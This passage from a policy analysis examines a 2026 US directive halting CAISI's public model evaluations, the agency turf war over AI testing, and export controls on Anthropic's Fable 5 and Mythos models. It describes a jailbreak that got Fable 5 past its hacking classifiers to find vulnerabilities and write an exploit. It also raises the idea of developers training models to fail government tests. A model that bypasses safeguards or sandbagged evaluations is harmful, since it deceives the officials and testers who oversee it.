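Developers could also game a threshold if they knew it. If the limit were 50 tasks, a company might release a model that solved 49, or train its model to fail tasks that looked like the government's. That would give officials a false sense of security, which is worse than an inflated score. Keeping the threshold secret makes this harder. But in August, Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry, as well as the public, did not know the thresholds, which models were covered or who the trusted partners were. Without that information, developers cannot plan for a review, and outsiders cannot check that the NSA treats rival companies alike.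 The government could limit gaming with less secrecy by publishing the general standard and changing the tasks for each test.

The most persuasive reason concerns intelligence methods. The NSA both protects American military networks and breaks into foreign ones. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the agency was using a version of Mythos experimentally for both purposes, including to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A benchmark based on that work might contain flaws that American spies were exploiting, and the targets would repair those flaws if the tasks became public.

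In classified testing, even a score could reveal secrets. Suppose the NSA announced that a commercial model had found 15 of 20 flaws that the agency was keeping secret. A foreign government would learn that it could probably find many of the NSA's secret flaws by running the same model on its own systems. The ordinary rules on classification plainly cover such a result. But this reasoning applies only to tests that draw on the NSA's secrets. CAISI's published hacking results came from known browser flaws, a university's challenges and simulated networks, which reveal nothing about American spying.

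### From the order to the June directive

The NSA therefore has good reason to keep its tests secret, at least those based on intelligence work, but this didn't require CAISI to stop publishing. The order doesn't forbid publication or change CAISI's assignment from the Commerce Secretary to lead unclassified evaluations. Section 5 preserves the legal authority of department heads, so Lutnick could have let CAISI continue. The law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor predicted that the review of frontier models would operate as "a classified intelligence function", but it was describing the NSA's process. One agency can run secret tests while another runs public ones, just as the NSA studies software flaws in secret while other researchers study them publicly.

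The order is also narrower than the directive appears to have been. Section 3 covers only cyber abilities. CAISI also assesses biological and chemical abilities, safeguards, political censorship and resistance to hijacking, and no account of the directive mentions an exception for those subjects. Applying the order alone would have meant withholding only the cyber results. Biological findings may be even more sensitive, but the reason for withholding them would have to come from outside the order.

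The clause on sharing assessments "as appropriate" weakens the argument further, because it shows that Trump expected at least some results of the classified process to reach developers and researchers. The agencies could choose to share results only with people who have security clearances, so the clause doesn't guarantee that the public will see any. Still, an order that allows agencies to share some of the NSA's own results would be an odd reason to suppress all of CAISI's.

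The timing can support either side. When the *Journal* reported the directive on 9 June, the classified process did not exist yet, so CAISI had no results from it to reveal. The agencies had until 1 August to create it, and Defense One pointed out that even late-August remarks by the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not establish that the early-access programme was fully operational. But officials in June could not yet know what the NSA would want to protect, which was a reason to pause until the rules were ready.

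CAISI's scores could, for example, have helped outsiders work out the secret threshold. If it published hacking scores of 30, 45, 55 and 70 for four models, and people later learned that only the last two were covered, they could infer that the threshold was equivalent to a score between 45 and 55 on CAISI's test. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of harmless facts if together they reveal something that needs protection. However, outsiders would also need to know which models are covered, and the administration has kept that list secret, so it could protect the threshold without stopping CAISI's reports.

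The instruction to stop publishing also suggests that CAISI's reports were unclassified, because publishing classified reports would already have been illegal. If someone at CAISI had thought a finding needed classification but lacked the authority to decide, then under Executive Order 13526 CAISI would have protected the finding and sent it to an agency with that authority, which would have had 30 days to decide.

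An informal instruction avoids the safeguards that come with classification. An official who classifies a document must normally be identifiable on it, give a reason and set a date or event for its release, and may not classify it to hide errors or embarrassment. With the June directive, the public has no document, no stated reason and no end date. Officials cannot rely on the authority of the classification system for a decision they made outside it, though they may have had good motives, since giving an instruction was quicker than classifying each report.

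CAISI's July reports are also hard to reconcile with the argument. Both gave hacking scores, and section 3(a) refers to "AI models" with no exception for Chinese or open-weight ones. According to Nextgov, the White House did not tell developers until 4 August, after both reports had appeared, that the voluntary testing excluded open-weight models. Officials had therefore accepted public reporting on hacking abilities before the classified process was due to be ready. At most, the order explains a short pause in reports on the hacking abilities of American models while the agencies decided what to protect.

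## The dispute over which agency leads model testing

Executive Order 14409 left CAISI free to publish, so the officials who stopped its reports may have had another reason. They may have been competing with the Commerce Department for control of model testing. By publishing reports, CAISI reminded companies and Congress that the government already had a testing office, which was inconvenient for anyone who wanted another agency in charge.

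### Burns, Fall and the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes *The Washington Post* as reporting that the White House forced him out. Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Some senior White House figures had not heard about the appointment in advance.

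The Commerce Department gave the conservative news site The Daily Signal a milder account, saying it had chosen someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The *Post*'s account is more likely, because the department had just hired Burns and had no obvious reason of its own to reverse that decision within four days. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, also blamed the Anthropic connection and called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal".

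The episode is better evidence of hostility to Anthropic than of a plan to weaken CAISI. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had also been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research and had worked on defence programmes at the White House science office, according to Johnson in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. That is a strong background for leading national security tests. Still, the White House had shown it could overrule Commerce on who ran CAISI.

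At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios to help manage CAISI. A senior Commerce official said this to The Information in October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If the official was right, Cairncross may have given the June directive as a co-manager, at Lutnick's invitation. It is unclear whether Cairncross accepted, and the official had an interest in making Commerce look cooperative, but the invitation does not fit well with a simple hostile takeover.

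### Plans to move testing out of Commerce

Long before the directive, some officials wanted other agencies to do this work. In mid-2025 Kratsios pointed to the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as able to evaluate whether AI helps with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Horizon, which places technical specialists in government jobs, recounted this in June 2026 in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

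In April, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) was discussing a framework for Pentagon-led testing. One of Axios's sources said that work on it had started before Anthropic released Mythos. If so, alarm about Mythos may have sped up the plan but did not cause it.

ONCD also proposed a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. In May, as Trump prepared to travel to China, *The Washington Post*'s *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* reported that the administration was sharply split over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role. One person described the contest between Commerce officials and national security aides as a "knife fight". The Next Web identified a third faction of aides who thought any regulation would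 slow the American industry.

These accounts rely on anonymous sources, some of whom were probably involved in the dispute. Still, there is good evidence of a split. The *Post*, Axios and *The Wall Street Journal* each reported disagreements from their own sources, and in October a White House official openly complained to The Information about coordination with Commerce.

### The deleted announcement

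On 5 May CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the afternoon of Monday 11 May, the announcement page showed only an error message. The link later led to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the change. The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. *The Washington Post* linked the removal to sensitivities in ONCD.

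The deletion is hard to explain as a security measure. The page named the companies and described the testing in general terms, without giving any results, and reporters had already been writing about the agreements for days.

A security official could have objected to one sentence, in which NIST said that developers frequently gave models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI. Foreign spies might conclude from it that a small civilian office was worth breaking into. But an official with that worry could have asked NIST to cut the sentence.

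White House staff may also have wanted to control the timing of announcements. On 4 May *The New York Times* reported that the administration was considering an executive order on testing models. That week a White House official told Axios that any policy announcement "will come directly from the president". CAISI made its announcement on 5 May, which may have annoyed people who wanted Trump to present the policy himself. If so, the dispute was over publicity, and not necessarily over who would run the tests.

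### The case for the security agencies

Horizon noted that the National Security Agency (NSA) has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent. Its director is responsible for the security of classified and military networks and also heads US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace. NSA staff have the clearances to compare a model's performance with what they know of real attacks by foreign governments, and to build tests around secret software flaws.

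The Treasury has much less experience with AI, but it has close links with the banks that attackers would target. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the department's new work on models or how much of it they could handle.

The other agencies were in worse condition. The administration had cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. ONCD had only a few dozen people and was losing some of its AI specialists. Of the bodies that gained influence in June, only the NSA clearly had the staff for difficult technical tests, and its expertise was mainly in hacking. The Energy Department's national laboratories would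 be a better choice for testing whether models could help someone make biological weapons, since they have the scientists and some have classified facilities.

It was also reasonable to object to Commerce leading the testing, because the department exists to promote economic growth and could be reluctant to find fault with an important American product. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department for this reason. Someone could therefore want to take testing away from Commerce for reasons other than gaining power.

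### The case for CAISI

CAISI already had its own tests and agreements with five developers. According to Transformer, it also had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. A foreign hospital, for example, might hesitate to buy an American model if the NSA had examined it before release, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks and might keep quiet about a weakness it found. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations.

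But the prediction that companies would walk away was probably too strong. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April, as Mitchell noted, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June. Developers also have a selfish reason to prefer CAISI, because it cannot block their releases.

Officials also had grounds to ask what CAISI was contributing. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws confidentially, as its agreements allow, and it had far less money than the British institute.

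The NSA and CAISI should probably share the work, with the NSA testing models' hacking abilities against secret material and CAISI handling the rest. The NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, according to Horizon.

### Winners and losers in June and July

ONCD reportedly led much of the drafting of the Executive Order, which did not assign CAISI a role by name. According to Gizmodo's summary, the *Journal* described the order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, though some officials complained that it duplicated CAISI's work. One of the two had told CAISI to stop publishing. A companion presidential memorandum on AI in national security gave the NSA several more tasks and left out the Commerce Department.

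The lobbying firm BGR compared the signed order with the draft Trump refused to sign in May and found that no mandate for CAISI had been removed, so CAISI had probably lost the argument over who leads model testing before the draft was finished. BGR's finding contradicts a report in The Next Web that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, which would make the signed order look like a deliberate demotion.

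The winners soon disagreed with each other. By 18 June Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies believed Cairncross had not acted urgently enough, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said Cairncross and Bessent were working closely together.

Lutnick had meanwhile regained favour by imposing export controls on Anthropic, and Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington, but CAISI benefited less than Lutnick did. Transformer found that CAISI played only a minor part in that summer's decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, although Fall had reportedly been briefed on what Anthropic's model could do.

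Johnson gave a different impression in July, writing that the White House had elevated CAISI's work as a key way to determine which models were a large advance. Both accounts may be right, since senior officials could value CAISI's measurements while giving it little say in how to act on them.

Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. The Commerce Department confirmed the departure to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become acting director of CAISI. The department gave no public reason for the resignation.

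Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick for one in a letter on 13 August (Khanna 2026). He also asked why Burns had left, why CAISI had removed the May announcement and why officials had blocked its reports. He accused the White House of ousting both directors. The accusation is well supported for Burns but not for Fall, and Khanna writes elsewhere in the letter that Fall resigned. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, and Lutnick is not known to have answered publicly.

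### The White House takes a larger role

On 29 September, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Fox Business). CAISI then changed its name to match. The order covered every federal agency, so the new name is not evidence that CAISI had gained or lost influence.

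Trump's next step affected the contest more directly. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting with leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among the members. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the force with Clayton.

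Clayton thus became the coordinator of federal AI policy while running the office where, in the spring, ONCD had wanted to put its evaluation centre. The government is not known to have built that centre. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, a White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decision-makers.

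In the November Associated Press story that ABC News carried, former officials described a looser arrangement of informal reporting to a White House office. It may have been an early stage of the October plan or a substitute for it.

Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. They also feared that officials would alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. Supporters of the change argued that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

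The supporters have a point, since CAISI had little money and no statutory independence to lose. But the critics' concern is more serious while CAISI's results on American models stay secret. If CAISI published them, outsiders could compare them with the British institute's findings and might notice if someone had softened CAISI's results. Without publication, outsiders have to trust officials who also want American companies to succeed.

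### Security or control

Officials would have had reason to restrict CAISI whether they wanted to protect dangerous information or to control model testing, but the restrictions would have differed somewhat. If they had cared only about security, they would have left harmless announcements alone and probably allowed reports on Chinese models, which contained no confidential American material. Both kinds of publication drew attention to CAISI, which would have given officials who wanted control a reason to stop them.

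| | If security were the only motive | If control were the only motive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 May announcement | It stays online | It comes down | It came down within six days |
| CAISI's testing | It continues | It moves to another agency | It continued |
| Reports on Chinese models | They continue | They stop | CAISI published two in July |
| Reports on American models after the White House took a larger role | They stay secret | They may start to appear | None had appeared by early December |

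The announcement supports the control explanation most clearly, especially if the *Post* was right about ONCD. Its removal shows that someone in the administration was willing to restrict CAISI's publicity without an obvious security reason. But the removal came four weeks before the directive, and different people may have made the two decisions.

CAISI's continued testing is weaker evidence than it looks, because no other civilian agency could easily have taken over its agreements and staff in June. Stopping its reports would have been an easy way to reduce its influence in the meantime, because CAISI has no legal powers and depends heavily on its reputation with companies and Congress.

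The July reports are hard to explain if officials only wanted control over testing, because they showed CAISI doing the work that ONCD had wanted to give to others. In its assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute, NIST gave average results for the most capable American models without naming them in the text. That would make sense if officials were protecting American companies' results and did not mind CAISI being visible.

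But those reports have other possible explanations. Lutnick was in a stronger position in July than in early June and may have persuaded the White House to allow them. The reports were also politically useful. Lutnick used the Kimi K3 assessment to declare that the United States still led in frontier AI, and a rival official would have found it awkward to block that message.

Khanna had a narrower complaint, that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its reports on Chinese models. The directive probably did not cause this omission, because CAISI had already left such findings out of its 1 May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than a month before the public heard of the directive. So although these findings would not help a hacker, their absence probably does not count against the security explanation.

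CAISI's leaders began reporting to the White House in the autumn, but by early December it had still published no results on American models. This suggests that officials had some reason for secrecy besides rivalry with Commerce. If Cairncross had silenced CAISI only because it belonged to Commerce, he would have had less reason to keep it silent after the change, and he could have published its results and taken some of the credit. Officials may have had security concerns, or they may have wanted to spare American companies embarrassment. This evidence is weak, however, because only two months had passed and CAISI had not published separate assessments of American models in the year before the directive either.

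An official could easily have held both motives. Someone who believes that models' hacking abilities are a matter for intelligence agencies will want the NSA to lead the tests and will also think public reports are careless. Cairncross's job encouraged both views, since he oversaw cybersecurity policy and his office had drafted the order that moved the work away from CAISI. Rivalry helps explain why officials gave CAISI a broad instruction instead of asking it to remove sensitive details. They later allowed the reports on Chinese models to appear, which concern about security helps explain.

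## Government restrictions on Anthropic's models

In 2026 the administration also restricted who could use AI models, especially Anthropic's. Restricting a model takes it away from people who might misuse it, while stopping reports about the model leaves it available and keeps the public from learning what it can do.

The same fear could explain both the restrictions on Anthropic's models and the instruction to CAISI to stop publishing assessments. If a model is dangerous enough to withdraw, a report on how to get past its safeguards may be too dangerous to publish. But withdrawing a model also makes findings about it more valuable, because the public needs them to judge whether the government was right to withdraw it.

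### The export-control directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day *The Wall Street Journal* reported the instruction to CAISI. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected.

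Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the problem with White House officials during a call about another matter. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials. The White House asked the NSA to help review the findings, and the agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

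Within hours, at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details, a source at the company told Axios. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* summarises a Politico account in which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took part in the day's tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At least one official was therefore involved both in telling CAISI to stop publishing model assessments and in restricting Fable 5.

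Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter.

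The letter applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans.

#### What Amazon found

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had prompted the model in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same problems, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

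Anthropic uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, which creates a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests in this margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. Anthropic rated Amazon's technique as minor.

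Administration officials described a much worse problem, telling Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that was true, Fable 5 was a serious danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged the version with fewer safeguards too risky for general release.

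The public evidence favours Anthropic's account. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said its researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many other cybersecurity experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted (Sy and Hudgins). But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and the NSA may have tried the technique on harder tasks than Amazon did.

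Officials may also have worried that China could gain access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* tied the decision to this concern and noted that China might try to copy the model through distillation. A better safeguard against jailbreaks would only partly address that concern.

#### The legal power

Lutnick used an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. He cited a regulation on exports that could serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

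Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the regulation fit Lutnick's letter poorly. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners except lawful US residents. It is also unclear whether letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's parameters or code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

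The Commerce Department could reply that distillation lets users extract much of what a model can do. The essay compares this to giving a foreigner a finished copy of ordinary software, which is not a deemed export even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the restriction ended a week later.

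#### How the restriction ended

Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a general rule of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases.

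On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies on it, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

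By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. These promises go well beyond repairing one flaw, so officials probably wanted more cooperation from Anthropic as well as a safer Fable 5.

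### The spring dispute over Mythos Preview

The White House had already tried to limit access to Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking capabilities had alarmed officials in April. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Anthropic wanted to give it to roughly 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. A Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore reports that an anonymous official confirmed on 29 April that the administration opposed the plan.

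Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. Each additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. If Anthropic ran short of computing power, existing users would get worse service, including the federal agencies that were by then testing Mythos. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

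The opposition softened within weeks. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

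This quarrel helps explain why the June decision came so quickly. The *Post* reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5, so Amazon's finding may have given officials an opportunity to take a step that some of them already wanted. The NSA also advised the White House on the jailbreak, and its earlier push for controls means it was not a neutral judge of how to respond.

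### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept a similar term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) took these dates from a later court opinion.

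The government had never before applied this label to an American business. Military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using it.

The dispute went to two courts because Hegseth relied on two statutes, Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief. In California, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation and the wider federal ban in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic and blocked that designation permanently, finding unlawful retaliation and a denial of due process. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security" was not a "blank check" for retaliation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

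A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone "may sabotage" a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas found ample support for the department's conclusion. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing military operation abroad. He also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

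Judge Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems closer to the statute's language about sabotage, though an army has reason to avoid software that may refuse an order. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

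Both rulings stood in the meantime. One designation was unlawful and the other remained in force.

Some observers suspected that the export controls were punishment for this dispute. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, rejected the idea, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He has a good argument, since the complaint came from Amazon and the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. But officials told Fox Business that their dealings with Anthropic over Fable 5 had created a lack of trust, and the months of earlier conflict probably also made them less willing to accept the company's assurances.

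### How the cases compare

| | Evidence shown | Legal basis | Chance to contest | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to wider Mythos access | None in public | None announced | Private talks | A few weeks |
| Supply chain designation | A written determination and supporting memorandum, which judges reviewed | Two procurement statutes | A chance to respond after the decision, then two court cases | Since March, with one designation still in force |
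| Export-control directive | Verbal evidence to Anthropic, none in public | Export-control law, in a doubtful application | Private talks and a user's lawsuit | 18 days |
| June directive to CAISI | None in public | None announced | No known procedure | Six months, with no announced end |

Officials' security concerns varied. In the spring and in June, they feared that hostile users would get hold of a model's hacking abilities, and Lutnick acted in June because Fable 5's restrictions seemed too weak. In the Pentagon case, they feared that the model would refuse to do what the military wanted, and Hegseth objected in March that Claude had too many restrictions. A government can reasonably want a model that obeys its own soldiers and refuses criminals, but only the concern about criminals is relevant to keeping CAISI's findings from attackers.

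Even the fear of hostile users is a better reason for the export controls than for the halt on reports. If Amazon's technique did unlock dangerous abilities, disabling Fable 5 removed them immediately. Withholding a CAISI report about Fable 5 would have left the model available to the same people. It could have hidden only the exact prompts that got past the safeguards, and that would have helped only until Anthropic blocked them.

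The June directive most resembles the spring dispute, because in both cases officials made their wishes known without publishing an order. Anthropic could negotiate over Mythos Preview because it had a product to offer and lawyers to defend it. The businesses and researchers who read CAISI's reports had no part in the decision and little to bargain with.

### The administration's defence

A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging" Anthropic "for hours" to cooperate, as IAPP recounted. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in comments to Fox Business. The outlet also reported that the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new Executive Order. Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the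 company had refused to fix anything and said officials had given no details in their first call.

The government had a reasonable case for acting fast. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and an attacker might have needed only hours to use a serious jailbreak, so waiting for a full investigation could have meant acting too late. This justifies a short emergency suspension, but it does less to explain why officials still had not published their evidence after Anthropic had blocked the technique.

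Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the suspension was prudent or mistaken. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and who had prepared them, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether other available models had the same ability, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the restriction. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary, so secrecy was not a sufficient reason to withhold them.

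An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. Other companies could not plan around that bar without knowing how officials measured it. The Brennan Center pointed out that the Commerce Department had acted before the classified testing process could have been rolled out.

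### What a CAISI assessment could have added

A test could largely have settled the disagreement between Anthropic and the officials. CAISI could have collected, say, 50 hacking tasks that Mythos 5 could do and weaker models could not, then tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5. If Fable 5 had completed 40 of them, the officials would have been right that the bypass gave access to the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic would have been right that the technique gave attackers nothing new if Fable 5 had completed none. CAISI could have published the number of completed tasks without releasing the tasks or prompts.

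CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the centre's researchers had examined both the old and new versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI published no assessment of its own, so the public learned of its findings from Anthropic, the model's developer.

Anthropic's summary is an unsatisfactory source for CAISI's results, even if it is fair. The company did not give scores, describe the tests, or say whether CAISI had expressed any reservations or when it tested the old safeguards. If CAISI had judged them extraordinarily strong before 12 June, officials overrode or ignored their own testers, but if it reached that view only afterwards, its work may have helped persuade Lutnick to lift the controls.

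A full report could not have been ready in time for the decision, because officials acted about a day after Jassy's call and CAISI took a month after GLM-5.2's release to publish on that model. But a report could have come out earlier as a baseline. Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A short summary of those tests on 9 June would have let officials, companies and Congress compare Amazon's finding with what the government already knew.

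CAISI could also have published a summary in July, once the new classifier was in place. Anthropic and its partners were then drafting a common scale that rates jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. A government score on those four points would have helped attackers very little, and it would have shown other developers what kind of flaw could make them lose a product.

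The June directive may not be the only reason no such summary appeared. CAISI was not visibly reporting on American models before the directive, and it shares results with developers confidentially. But Anthropic had already publicly described the flaw, the repair and CAISI's favourable verdict, so confidentiality was a weak reason for CAISI not to publish its own conclusion.

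## The legal grounds for keeping the testing framework secret

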